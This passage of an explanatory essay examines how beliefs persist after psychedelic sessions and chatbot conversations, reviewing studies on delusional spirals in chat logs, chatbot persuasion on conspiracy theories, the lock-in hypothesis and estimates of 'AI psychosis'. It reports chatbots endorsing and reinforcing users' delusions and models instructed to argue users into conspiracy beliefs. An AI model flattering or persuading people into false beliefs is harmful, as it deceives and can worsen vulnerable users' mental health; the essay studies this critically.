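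One likely reason is that people think of explanations for a result, and those explanations still seem plausible after the result is discredited. A student with a high score might have decided that she was good at reading emotions because she had a depressed friend. After she learns that the score was fake, having that friend can still seem like a reason to think she is good at it. Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross tested this idea in 1980 by giving people invented case histories that linked risk-taking to being either a good or a bad firefighter. People kept believing in the link after learning that the cases were fictitious, and more so if they had written down an explanation for it.

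Chatbots are very good at producing explanations. A user who learns that one test result was invented may still have fifty pages of reasons why the theory ought to work, many of which never mentioned the test. Those reasons could plausibly lock in the belief. But participants in the 1975 and 1980 experiments had staked little on their beliefs, and the experimenters withdrew the evidence and soon afterward measured how much belief remained. The results do not show that the beliefs would have lasted for months.

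### Acting on the belief

Spending money on a belief can make people surer of it. In 1968, Robert Knox and James Inkster reported that people at a racetrack who had just placed a $2 bet were more confident in their horse than people who were about to place one. The horse's chances had not improved, but people who had already bet would have to admit they had made a bad bet if they changed their minds.

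Writing down a judgement seems to have a similar effect. In a 1955 experiment by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, students judged the lengths of lines while hearing other people give wrong answers. Those who had first written down their own answers were much less likely to go along with the group. Commitment protected correct beliefs in this experiment, but it could presumably protect false ones just as well.

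Besides writing his belief down, Brooks had warned government agencies and convinced some of his friends. Giving up the theory meant admitting to all of them that he had been wrong, but he still gave it up soon after Gemini contradicted him. Acting on a belief can also help correct it by bringing it to the attention of people who know better. If one of the experts Brooks wrote to had explained the mistake, he might have given up the theory sooner.

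### Revised beliefs after psilocybin

The REBUS theory predicts that psychedelics weaken beliefs during the trip, and that the beliefs later become firm again, perhaps in a different form. Zeifman, Spriggs and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both stages in *From relaxed beliefs under psychedelics (REBUS) to revised beliefs after psychedelics (REBAS)*. They asked 11 healthy people who had never taken a psychedelic to name four of their beliefs and rate how certain they were of each, from 0 to 100. Everyone took 1 mg of psilocybin, which has little or no noticeable effect, and then 25 mg four weeks later. Participants did not know the doses or their order.

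| Belief | Certainty the day before 25 mg | About 4.5 hours after | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something negative about themselves | 72 | 57 | 50 |
| Something positive about themselves | 84 | 76 | 89 |
| Something negative about a person they disliked | 78 | 69 | 79 |
| Something positive about a person they loved | 97 | 97 | 93 |

Only two of these changes from the day before the session were statistically significant: the fall in negative beliefs about the self after four weeks and the smaller rise in positive ones. The falls on the day of the session were not significant, but they may understate the drug's effect because participants gave their ratings after it had mostly worn off.

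The averages suggest that what happens after a session matters. Certainty about the disliked person dipped and then returned to its starting level, while certainty about the negative self-belief kept falling after the drug had left the body. Zeifman and colleagues suggest that people may re-evaluate their beliefs in the following weeks, perhaps with the help of integration, the period when a person makes sense of the session. All the participants had an integration session, so the study can't show whether integration made a difference.

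People whose certainty about the negative self-belief fell more on the day of the session also reported larger gains in well-being four weeks later (a correlation of −0.82). With only 11 participants, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about −0.4 to −0.95. Zeifman and colleagues conclude in their summary that the change in beliefs "mediates" the benefits of psilocybin, but they calculated only correlations. Someone who leaves a session in a good mood might both doubt that they are a failure and feel better a month later, without the first causing the second.

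The study has other weaknesses. The researchers did not correct for making many comparisons, and everyone took the large dose second. Certainty about the negative self-belief did not fall after the 1 mg dose, which makes it less likely that repeated questioning caused the later drop. But participants could probably tell which dose was the strong one.

The study's main limitation as evidence about lock-in is that it tracked beliefs people already had. Becoming less sure that you are a failure differs from acquiring a new conviction, and a single follow-up at four weeks gives little evidence of how long either would last. *Pivotal mental states* proposes that psychedelics and extreme stress can both make the brain unusually plastic, so that people learn quickly and can change lastingly for better or worse, depending on the context. If so, a psychedelic may make lasting change possible, while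 the surroundings largely determine what kind of change occurs.

### The company a person keeps

Timmermann and colleagues found that four weeks after a psychedelic ceremony, people believed slightly more in fatalism, the idea that the future is already settled (d = 0.25). After six months, this belief was no longer significantly raised. Non-physicalist beliefs had also risen at four weeks, but they were slightly higher still at six months. The same people had taken the same drugs at the same ceremonies, so the drug alone does not obviously explain why only fatalism faded.

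Timmermann and colleagues suggest that the explanation lies in psychedelic culture. Other realms and universal consciousness come up often in books, art and conversation about psychedelics, but fate comes up much less. Someone who comes home believing in a conscious universe will therefore keep encountering the idea, while a new fatalist may never hear fate mentioned again.

This explanation is a conjecture, because the study did not measure what participants read or whom they talked to after the ceremony. One reason to doubt it is that fatalism lasted among people taking a psychedelic for the first time, with an effect of 0.46 at four weeks and 0.39 at six months. If psychedelic culture ignores fatalism, it should have faded in them too. In the sample as a whole, the initial rise in fatalism was also smaller, so a modest decline was enough to make it statistically undetectable. A better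 test would be to ask participants how much time they had spent with other psychedelic users since the ceremony, and see whether this predicted which beliefs they kept.

The study has more direct evidence on how the group affected beliefs at the start. Timmermann and colleagues built a path model, a set of linked regressions that estimates how well one measurement predicts the next. It runs roughly as follows:

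1. Before the ceremony, participants reported their beliefs and how easily they become absorbed in experiences. Hours before it began, they also rated how much they felt at one with the group.
2. These ratings, along with age and gender, predicted emotional synchrony, the feeling of having shared emotions with the others during the ceremony.
3. Emotional synchrony predicted a larger shift away from physicalism four weeks later.
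4. The strength of this last link depended on peer conformity, a person's general tendency to go along with the people around them.

The researchers had also expected the intensity of visions and of mystical experience to predict the shift in beliefs. Neither was a significant predictor, and they dropped both from the model. This is surprising if people change their beliefs because of a feeling of revelation, since the mystical experience questionnaire includes items about that feeling. In this sample, sharing the experience with others was a better predictor.

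The model was exploratory, and dropping predictors that don't work tends to make the remaining ones look better than they are. The proposed sequence fits the data well, but other sequences might too. For example, people who were already starting to accept the group's worldview might have felt more in tune with everyone and also changed their beliefs more. The model also stops at four weeks, so it covers how people adopt beliefs in a group, but not whether the group helps them keep those beliefs.

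### How a delusion persists in a conversation

A chatbot can provide some of the reinforcement that a group does, and its conversations leave a written record. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the same 19 people's chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied to estimate what kept the delusions going. A language model had labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion.

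The researchers distinguished four pathways of influence, since a delusional message from either the user or the chatbot can affect later messages from either one. In their statistical model, each pathway has a running total that rises with every delusional message from its source and decays with every turn. The total builds up if new delusional messages arrive before the influence of earlier ones has died away. The model uses these totals to predict whether the next message will endorse a delusion, and the researchers looked for the strengths and decay rates that best matched the logs.

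| Pathway | Turns for the influence of a message to halve | Share left after five turns | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on itself | 2.52 | 25% | × 3.0 |
| User on themselves | 2.40 | 24% | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | 1% | × 1.5 |
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | less than 0.1% | × 1.3 |

The last two columns follow from Mehta and colleagues' estimates. A user's delusional message had by far the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but it vanished within a few turns. The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest on average and lasted longest. Once high, it tended to stay detectably raised for 17 chatbot messages, compared with 10 messages for the user's influence on themselves.

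Users' and chatbots' influence on themselves decayed at almost the same rate, so decay doesn't explain the large gap between the two. Chatbots endorsed delusions nearly twice as often as users did, which gave their influence more chance to build up. Chatbots' stronger influence on themselves is also plausible because their earlier replies feed into their later ones.

Mehta and colleagues also tested whether the chatbots were just echoing the users. When they removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, its predictions became significantly worse. This is evidence that influence ran in both directions, but not proof, because one kind of message can help to predict another when something else causes both. For example, if a user spends the evening on a theory about time travel, both the user and the chatbot will keep producing delusional messages because that is the topic, and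 this could appear as influence in the model.

The labels may add to the problem. The labelling model read each message together with the three before it, so an obviously delusional message might have made the next three look delusional too. Human judges agreed with the model on about two-thirds of the user messages it flagged. The labels also describe only what people wrote, and someone can stop mentioning a theory and still be sure of it.

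### When the chatbot remembers

A conversation of seventeen messages is short compared with a spiral that lasts for weeks. A user who opens a new conversation leaves the old text behind, so the chatbot's earlier replies no longer influence its new ones unless it has stored something. In April 2025, OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory so that it could draw on a user's past conversations as well as saved notes.

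Stored memory could help a delusion persist from one chat to the next. If a saved note describes the user as the discoverer of a new branch of mathematics, the chatbot may treat the discovery as established from its first reply. A user who opens a new chat for a second opinion would then get something closer to a repeat of the first. They might also find the agreement more convincing than before, because they think the chatbot reached its view independently of the earlier chat.

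Memory could also help, for example if it recorded that the user had recently been in hospital with delusions. Mehta and colleagues did not estimate the effect of stored memory separately. Researchers could measure it without putting anyone at risk by giving a chatbot the same opening question with and without notes from a delusional conversation.

### How long do chatbot-induced beliefs last?

The best evidence that a chatbot can change beliefs for months comes from experiments in which the chatbot argued against conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of the belief in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes. A control group discussed an unrelated topic.

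In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, on a 0–100 scale. It had not measurably recovered ten days or two months later. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but when the researchers assumed that all of them had returned to their original belief, the reduction was still 12.7 points. The researchers corrected the work in September 2026. According to *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, the main analyses now include 2,044 people, and the researchers still conclude that belief fell by roughly 20% and that the effect remained after two months.

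The chatbot had less effect on beliefs that mattered more to people. Among those who rated the theory as extremely important to how they understood the world, belief fell by only about six points. This suggests that a belief becomes harder to dislodge as people connect it to their other beliefs.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had participants choose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and instructed a chatbot to argue either for or against it. The first of four experiments used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. One participant in a later experiment went from 49% to 99% certain that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour.

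Nobody knows how long these new beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers corrected them straight away. Participants learned that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief then fell by 19.2 points, to well below its starting level, and the participant who had been 99% certain ended at 10%.

These results seem to conflict with belief perseverance, since students in the 1975 experiments kept part of their false impression. But Ross and his colleagues only told students that the evidence was fake, while the chatbot also gave its participants reasons to think the theory was wrong. Some of these participants may also have rated the theory lower because they were annoyed at having been deceived. All of them had been unsure about the theory an hour earlier, and they had not told anyone about their new belief or acted on it.

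The last of the four experiments suggests that a short conversation does not easily lead people to commit publicly to a belief. Participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the chat and said how likely they were to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude Opus 4.6 argued for it, private belief rose by 23 points out of 100, but the share willing to post in support rose by only about nine percentage points, a rise that could have been due to chance. If public commitment helps a belief last, most of these participants had not reached that stage.

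A third set of experiments tested for effects on how people interpreted later events. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, had a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories within days of the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Both times, belief fell by about seven points more than in a control group. Two months after the attempt on Trump, another gunman hid on Trump's property and was later charged with attempted assassination. The odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about this second incident were about half as high among people who had argued with the chatbot as among others.

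The follow-up to the Kirk experiment, about a month later, was less encouraging. The conversation had made no detectable difference to conspiracy beliefs about an attack on a church in Michigan, though participants scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs. Both follow-ups tested only whether the original change had spread to other beliefs, which is a harder test to pass than whether it had lasted.

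The two-month result may not apply to false beliefs. Someone who stops believing the moon landings were faked will find that most newspapers, teachers and search results support their new view, while someone who has just started believing it will meet disagreement almost everywhere. A false belief from a single conversation might therefore fade faster than an accurate belief that replaced a false one, unless the person finds a community that shares it or goes back to the chatbot every day.

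### Could a whole population get stuck?

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask whether language models could entrench false beliefs in a whole population. They call it "lock-in" when one set of beliefs becomes dominant and the alternatives disappear. They worry about a loop in which developers train a model on what people say, people adopt the model's views, and developers then train the next model on what those people say.

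In their mathematical version, a group of users and one AI system all estimate an unknown quantity. Each user collects their own evidence and also listens to the AI, whose estimate combines everyone's views. Users treat the AI as an independent source, although its estimate partly reflects their own opinions. They therefore count the same evidence twice, report their increased confidence to the AI, and then count the evidence again.

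Whether this gets out of hand depends on three numbers: how many users there are, how much weight the AI gives each user's view, and how much weight each user gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's view as much as one's own. The group gets stuck on a false answer if

number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which old confidence grows each time it goes round the loop. With 100 users and both kinds of trust at 0.09, the factor is 0.81, so the echo dies away and new evidence leads everyone to the truth. If both kinds of trust are 0.11, the factor is 1.21. The echo then grows exponentially and outweighs the new evidence, so any errors the group made early on become permanent.

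The formula also applies to one person with one chatbot. When the chatbot fully adopts the user's opinion (a trust of 1), the belief gets stuck if the user trusts the chatbot even slightly more than themselves. This resembles a delusional spiral, though the model leaves out everyone else the user might talk to. For large groups, the formula may exaggerate the danger, because people probably give less weight to a source that pools millions of opinions than the model assumes. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that fact-checking and AI systems with their own sources of knowledge would work against lock-in.

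They also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on topics such as population decline. Another copy acted as a trusted authority that summarised everyone's views and sent the summary back to them. The opinions converged near one extreme on all four topics. But the simulated people never received new evidence, so the simulations could not show that these people would have resisted it.

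Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations from 167,062 people on a website that gave access to OpenAI's models, and measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were. On their main measure, variety took a downward turn at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Over the whole year, however, it fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they tracked the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after the switches, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

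Something else may have changed on those dates, such as the tasks people found the new version useful for. Less variety in what people type also does not amount to lock-in. Users might ask a chatbot about fewer moral questions without changing their minds on any of them, and the data do not show whether the remaining ideas were false or whether anyone had become less willing to give them up.

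## How common is the problem, and is the chatbot the cause?

The people in the chat-log studies came forward because they felt a chatbot had harmed them, so their cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens. The psychiatrist John Torous expected a wave of patients at his clinic after reading about AI psychosis in the news, but it never came, according to Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, however, noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI and searched the centre's records to count them.

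### 28 patients out of 215,712

Zachary Bergson and colleagues published the results of that search in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that 215,712 people received mental health care at Vanderbilt between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. The team classed 28 of them, about one in 7,700, as having AI psychosis.

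The Russian science journalist Лищук (2026) describes the method in more detail in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*. The team searched the notes for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI" and kept the patients diagnosed with psychosis. This left 73 people, with a median age of 32. Three raters then read the notes and sorted the patients into groups.

| Group | Patients | In their first psychotic episode |
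|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis (chatbot use made symptoms worse) | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Neutral chatbot use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| Delusions about AI, but no record of chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |

The raters also assigned the chatbot one of four roles in each case of AI psychosis, using a typology that Torous and two co-authors had proposed in *The Lancet*. In 18 cases (64%), they judged it an amplifier, which worsened existing symptoms by reinforcing distorted ideas. In six (21%), it was the object of the delusion. Only three cases involved a catalyst, meaning the chatbot set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person. In the last case it was a co-author, meaning the patient and the chatbot had developed a harmful story together over many exchanges.

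Seventeen patients were having their first psychotic episode, but the raters thought the chatbot had started the symptoms in at most three. A first episode often builds up over weeks or months before anyone diagnoses it, and a chatbot can make it worse during that time without having caused it.

### What the classification can and cannot show

The Vanderbilt team defined AI psychosis as psychosis that chatbot use had made worse. It is disputed whether chatbots make psychosis worse, yet the raters had to decide this for each patient from notes that clinicians had written for other purposes. Psychiatric News lists the rating system's lack of clinical validation as a limitation, meaning nobody has shown that the ratings match what a thorough investigation of each case would find.

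The four roles also overlap. A rater could justify any of the four for Ms. A, the patient who thought she was in contact with her dead brother. It was her first psychosis (catalyst), but she was already sleepless and prone to magical thinking (amplifier). She and ChatGPT built up the story together (co-author), and ChatGPT became part of her delusions (object).

None of the roles covers a patient whose heavy chatbot use was a result of the illness. Someone in a manic episode may talk to ChatGPT until dawn for the same reason they ring old friends at 3 a.m. If the notes mention late-night chats alongside worsening symptoms, a rater could easily conclude that the chats made the symptoms worse.

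The count of 28 is probably lower than the number of Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis involved a chatbot. Cases could be found only if staff had written something about AI, and most clinicians did not routinely ask about it. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI, and some of them may have been using chatbots without anyone recording it. If all of them were, and it made them worse, the total would be 56. Other people with the problem may have gone to another hospital or never sought care. However, raters who knew what they were looking for may have blamed the chatbot in some cases where it made no difference.

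The percentage also depends on the denominator. The 215,712 patients include people treated for insomnia, depression and other conditions. If one in 20 had a psychotic disorder, the 28 cases would be 0.26% of the patients with psychosis, 20 times the published rate but still small.

Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers noted that this model was known for sycophancy. About 57% of the study period fell after the release, so we would expect about 16 cases in that time if they were spread evenly. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But many more people were using chatbots by 2025, and news coverage of AI psychosis gave clinicians more reason to ask about chatbots and record the answers. These changes could have produced the same increase even if GPT-4o had been no more sycophantic than earlier models.

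### OpenAI's estimate

OpenAI can see conversations that hospitals can't. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of people using ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Au Yeung and colleagues calculate that this would be roughly 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users the company reported at the time. They add that nobody outside the company has validated OpenAI's estimate. It is also more than a year old, and OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be comparable because its definitions and methods were still changing.

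OpenAI acknowledges that its detection system has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. When a condition is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases even if the system is very accurate. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is in such an emergency, which is 80,000 people out of 800 million. A system that catches 90% of them will flag 72,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.061% of everyone else, that adds about 488,000 people. The total matches the published estimate of 560,000, but only about one in eight of the people flagged is ill. These inputs are invented, and the system could equally be missing many real cases. Without the error rates, readers can't work out from the published estimate how many users are ill.

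OpenAI also estimated that 0.01% of messages showed such signs. This is one-seventh of the share of users who showed them, so the average flagged user sent one-seventh as many flagged messages in a week as the average user sends in total. If the average user sends 21 messages a week, the average flagged user sent three flagged messages. Some people in the group may have spent all day in a delusional spiral, as Allan Brooks did, but the average suggests that most did not, unless the system missed most of what they wrote.

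The estimate also doesn't show whether chatbots cause these problems. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300, so if people with schizophrenia use ChatGPT as much as everyone else, more than two million of them were among its weekly users. Many would have been well that week or talked about other things. Even so, 560,000 users might show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week even if chatbots had no effect on anyone's mental health.

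### Why the two numbers cannot be compared

| | Vanderbilt | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Patients receiving mental health care at one centre | Everyone using ChatGPT |
| Period | About 40 months | One week |
| What counts as a case | A diagnosis of psychosis, and notes suggesting that a chatbot made it worse | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in a conversation |
| Rate | 0.013% | 0.07% |

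These rates probably differ because OpenAI counted anyone who seemed unwell, whatever the reason, while the Vanderbilt team counted only patients whose notes linked their illness to a chatbot. Otherwise, the problem would be five times as common among ordinary ChatGPT users in a single week as among psychiatric patients over more than three years, which is hard to believe. Neither rate can be used to correct the other, because nobody knows how many of the users OpenAI flagged had a psychotic illness, how many of those saw a doctor, or how many of the doctors asked about chatbots.

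Both counts also leave out people who are convinced of something on poor evidence but are not ill. Brooks would not have met the Vanderbilt criteria without a diagnosis of psychosis, and OpenAI's estimate covers only apparent emergencies, which excludes calm conversations about a mistaken theory.

This group could be much larger than the group of people who become psychotic. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a YouGov poll from July 2026 in which roughly 10% to 20% of American adults said that AI systems are already conscious. That belief was also the most common theme among the delusions reported to the Human Line Project. A belief this common cannot by itself be a sign of psychosis, and the poll does not show how respondents arrived at it. To measure unearned conviction, researchers would need to ask a random sample of chatbot users what they had come to believe, how sure they were and why, and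 then have experts check the claims that can be checked.

### Four ways a chatbot could be involved

Even a perfect count of people who became psychotic while using chatbots would not show that the chatbots caused the psychosis. At least four explanations are possible, and they predict different things.

| Reading | What it claims | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The chatbot starts an episode that would not otherwise have happened | Heavy use comes before the first symptoms, and psychosis becomes more common as chatbots spread |
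| Amplifier | The chatbot makes existing symptoms worse or longer-lasting | Symptoms come first, worsen after supportive replies, and ease when the person cuts down |
| Theme | The chatbot only provides the subject of the delusion | Episodes are as common and as severe as before, and people who never use chatbots also have delusions about AI |
| Symptom | An episode already under way causes the heavy use | Sleeplessness or strange ideas come before the heavy use, and cutting down does not help by itself |

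More than one of these explanations can be true of the same person. Julia Sheffield, who worked on the Vanderbilt study, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are vulnerable to chatbots because "they are hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. On this account, the illness leads people to use the chatbot, which then makes the illness worse.

In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) argue against the idea that chatbot conversations trigger psychosis in healthy people. So many people use chatbots that, if this were true, clinics should be seeing far more cases. They think it more likely that chatbots worsen existing problems, and that people who are already vulnerable may seek out more intense conversations.

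Their argument is strong against the idea that chatbots commonly trigger psychosis, but it cannot exclude a rare effect. Suppose that 30 people in every 100,000 normally have a first episode of psychosis each year and chatbots add one more. The rate would rise by about 3%. Clinicians would not notice that, and changes in drug use or in how hospitals record diagnoses could easily hide it. Across a billion users, it would still mean 10,000 extra people having a first episode each year.

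The theme reading has the clearest support, at least as a description of some patients. It predicts cases like the 28 people at Vanderbilt who had delusions about AI but no record of using it. Delusions have also long drawn on new technology. Nielsen and Osler mention James Tilly Matthews, whose 1810 case history describes his belief that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him, and a patient in 1885 who believed that people were using a special machine to put disturbing images into his head. In *Machine madness*, Caldwell and Ho (2025) describe a case of AI psychosis in someone who also had a substance-induced psychosis, and likewise note that delusions often reflect the concerns of the wider society.

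But the chatbot's role as a theme of delusions cannot explain everything, because a chatbot can tell users they are right, which Matthews's imaginary air loom could not do. In the sycophancy experiments, agreement changed healthy people's confidence within minutes, so it would be surprising if it never affected people who were becoming ill. This makes the amplifier reading plausible, but those experiments did not involve psychosis.

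The high share of first episodes at Vanderbilt could mean that chatbots can trigger psychosis, or at least that people in early psychosis are especially vulnerable, but it could also reflect the patients' ages or how clinicians take histories. The patients with AI psychosis were younger than the others, and young adults are more likely to have a first episode and probably more likely to use chatbots heavily. Clinicians also tend to take a fuller history when someone first becomes psychotic, so they may be more likely to find out about the chatbot. Лищук reports that the groups did not differ significantly in past psychiatric admissions, prescriptions or suicide attempts, but with so few patients the study could have missed a real difference.

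It is also hard to tell whether ChatGPT was the cause when a patient gets better soon after losing access to it. People usually lose access because they have gone into hospital, where they also start taking antipsychotics, sleep properly and stop using drugs. Pierre and colleagues faced this problem with Ms. A, whose treatment changed several things at once.

### Studies that could separate them

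Knowing the order of events would help show whether the chatbot is the cause. López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. The messages are timestamped, so the logs could show whether a patient voiced the delusion before the chatbot encouraged it, and whether they stopped sleeping before their use increased. If the strange ideas nearly always came first, it would be hard to argue that the chatbot triggered them.

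However, researchers cannot tell from chat logs what would have happened without the chatbot. For that, they need a comparison group. Au Yeung and colleagues call for case registries and long-term studies of the people affected, and point out the lack of good data on the many people who use chatbots intensively without apparent harm. Researchers could also recruit people before they become ill, measure their sleep, symptoms and chatbot use every week, and test whether a rise in use predicts worse symptoms the following week, or the reverse.

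Such a study would be practical only with people already at high risk of psychosis. If 20% of them would normally have a first episode within two years, and heavy chatbot use raised this to 30%, researchers would need about 290 heavy users and 290 others to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the general population, they would need nearly 50 million people in each group to detect a rise from 30 to 31 cases per 100,000 with the same reliability.

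Even then, heavy users might differ from light users in ways that nobody measured. Random assignment would solve this. It would be unethical to give vulnerable people a chatbot designed to flatter them, but researchers could randomly choose some to receive help with cutting down, or a version of the chatbot that agrees less. If those people had fewer or milder episodes than the rest, the chatbot must have been contributing to the illness. If they did not, even though they had actually cut down, the theme and symptom readings would be more plausible.

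Changes to the chatbots offer an easier test. When a company replaces a very sycophantic model with a less sycophantic one, millions of people switch at about the same time for reasons unrelated to their mental health. Cases should then become fewer or milder if the trigger or amplifier reading is right, and should not change if either of the other two is. Vanderbilt's 28 cases are too few for this test, but a national health system might have enough if its clinicians asked everyone with psychosis about chatbots both before and after the change.

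### Is "AI psychosis" the right name?

Some researchers think AI psychosis is something new. Nielsen and Osler cite Preda, who calls it a "complex clinical syndrome". The preprint of the Vanderbilt study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes it as a new clinical phenomenon.

Au Yeung and colleagues set out the case for recognising a distinct condition without endorsing it. People have long had delusions about machines, but a machine that helps to build the delusion during a conversation is arguably new. The reported cases also look unlike typical chronic psychosis. Patients withdraw from other people but are intensely sociable with the chatbot. Some willingly let it make their decisions, whereas patients with classic delusions of control feel that an outside force controls them against their will. A recognised name might prompt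 clinicians to ask about chatbots and could give researchers a shared definition. Official recognition of gaming disorder similarly raised awareness of problem gaming.

These differences may partly reflect which cases attract attention. Au Yeung and colleagues also raise the possibility that existing diagnoses are enough. Psychiatrists already record stresses that contribute to an episode, and some reported cases might fit acute and transient psychotic disorder, which comes on suddenly and often clears up within weeks.

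Nielsen and Osler argue that AI psychosis is mostly "old wine in new bottles", a phrase they take from an earlier debate about delusions and the internet. They rely on the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers's distinction between the form of an experience and its content. Remembering, imagining and hallucinating a white mouse are experiences with the same content but different forms. Schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease can all lead someone to believe that the neighbours are spying on them, but each needs different treatment. Grouping patients together because their delusions involve AI would be like creating a diagnosis for delusions about neighbours.

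They also object to the term "AI-induced psychosis", comparing it to "job loss psychosis". Mental illness rarely has one cause, and even when a drug sets off a psychosis, the person's predispositions seem to matter. This is a good reason not to name an illness after one contributing factor, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether the factor contributes, since losing a job can certainly make someone ill.

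Part of the disagreement comes from how broadly people use the term "AI psychosis". *The Psychogenic Machine*, the 2025 study that tested chatbots with scripted delusions, defined it to include any psychiatric symptoms that began or worsened after intense chatbot use. Nielsen and Osler object that this would cover a person with an anxiety disorder who worried more and slept badly. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, several of the study's researchers have since adopted a narrower term, "AI-associated psychosis", which covers only psychotic symptoms and doesn't assume that the chatbot caused them. López González reports that Joseph Pierre, who treated Ms. A, also prefers this term. It seems the best term for patients like her.

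It does not suit someone like Brooks, and for such people Nielsen and Osler instead propose the idea of "existential drift". They argue that people's sense of what is real depends on others who see the same world from their own point of view and sometimes disagree. A chatbot has no point of view, but talking to it can feel like talking to another person. Someone who relies on it may therefore feel they are checking their ideas against a shared reality while moving further into a private one. This can happen gradually and need not involve psychosis or any delusion.

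Existential drift fits Brooks's repeated reality checks with ChatGPT very well. It fits less well with how quickly he gave up the theory in the end, since someone who had lost touch with the shared world should have been harder to bring back. Nielsen and Osler describe existential drift philosophically but don't measure it, and it is unclear how to distinguish it from an ordinary change of mind about something important.

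The name also has practical consequences. Nielsen and Osler worry that people who have fallen in love with a chatbot, or adopted an odd theory from one, will hide it from their families and doctors to avoid being called psychotic. They concede that an alarming name has helped put pressure on AI companies. Au Yeung and colleagues add that people who read about AI psychosis online, or hear about it from a chatbot, may start to interpret their own experiences that way. If this happens often, later cases will resemble one another more closely than the first ones did, and the condition will look more distinct than it is.

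## How far does the comparison with psychedelics hold?

Someone who comes home from a psilocybin session certain that the universe is conscious is far more confident than their evidence allows. So was Allan Brooks when he thought he could break bank encryption. The argument that drugs and chatbots lead people there in a similar way runs roughly as follows:

1. A feeling of insight makes people more confident in an idea, whether or not they have new evidence for it.
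2. Psychedelics make such feelings stronger and more frequent, and weaken the checks that would normally catch a bad idea.
3. Long conversations with chatbots do the same by other means.

Conclusion: Long conversations with chatbots can produce unearned conviction of the same kind as psychedelics do.

Feelings of insight can strengthen belief, but the measured effect is small. In the anagram experiments by Laukkonen and colleagues, an irrelevant aha moment raised belief by less than one point on a 12-point scale. Stronger feelings would need to have a much larger effect to explain a case like Brooks's, and no experiment has shown that they do. People do report more insight on psychedelics, but the FIBUS theory's prediction that the drugs also cause more false insights still needs testing.

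The claim about chatbots matters most, because without it the argument says nothing about them.

### Do chatbots give people aha moments?

Nobody appears to have measured noetic quality in chatbot users, or counted aha moments during the long personal conversations that end in delusional spirals. In the closest study, *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay, 2026), 20 programming students worked on two problems alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Every five minutes, a pop-up asked whether they had just had an aha moment, and the researchers compared the answers with recordings of the sessions. Students had significantly fewer aha moments with Copilot, even though more of their solutions were correct (32 out of 40, against 18 out of 40 without it).

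This is probably because insight often follows a struggle, which the assistant removed. The eight students who came up with their own ideas and used Copilot mainly to write the code had 49 aha moments, or about six each. The five who relied on Copilot at every step had seven in total. The students chose how to work, so the difference may partly reflect skill or motivation. Still, it suggests that Brooks, who let ChatGPT supply much of his theory, may have had fewer aha moments than if he had developed it alone.

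The comparison with Brooks is loose because the students' exercises were short and meant little to them personally. *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments* notes that people can also have aha moments when they fail to solve a problem and are then shown the solution. One of the programming students had an aha moment when Copilot produced code he had read about but could not write, and he said it increased his trust in the assistant. A chatbot that offers a new breakthrough every few minutes could produce many such moments.

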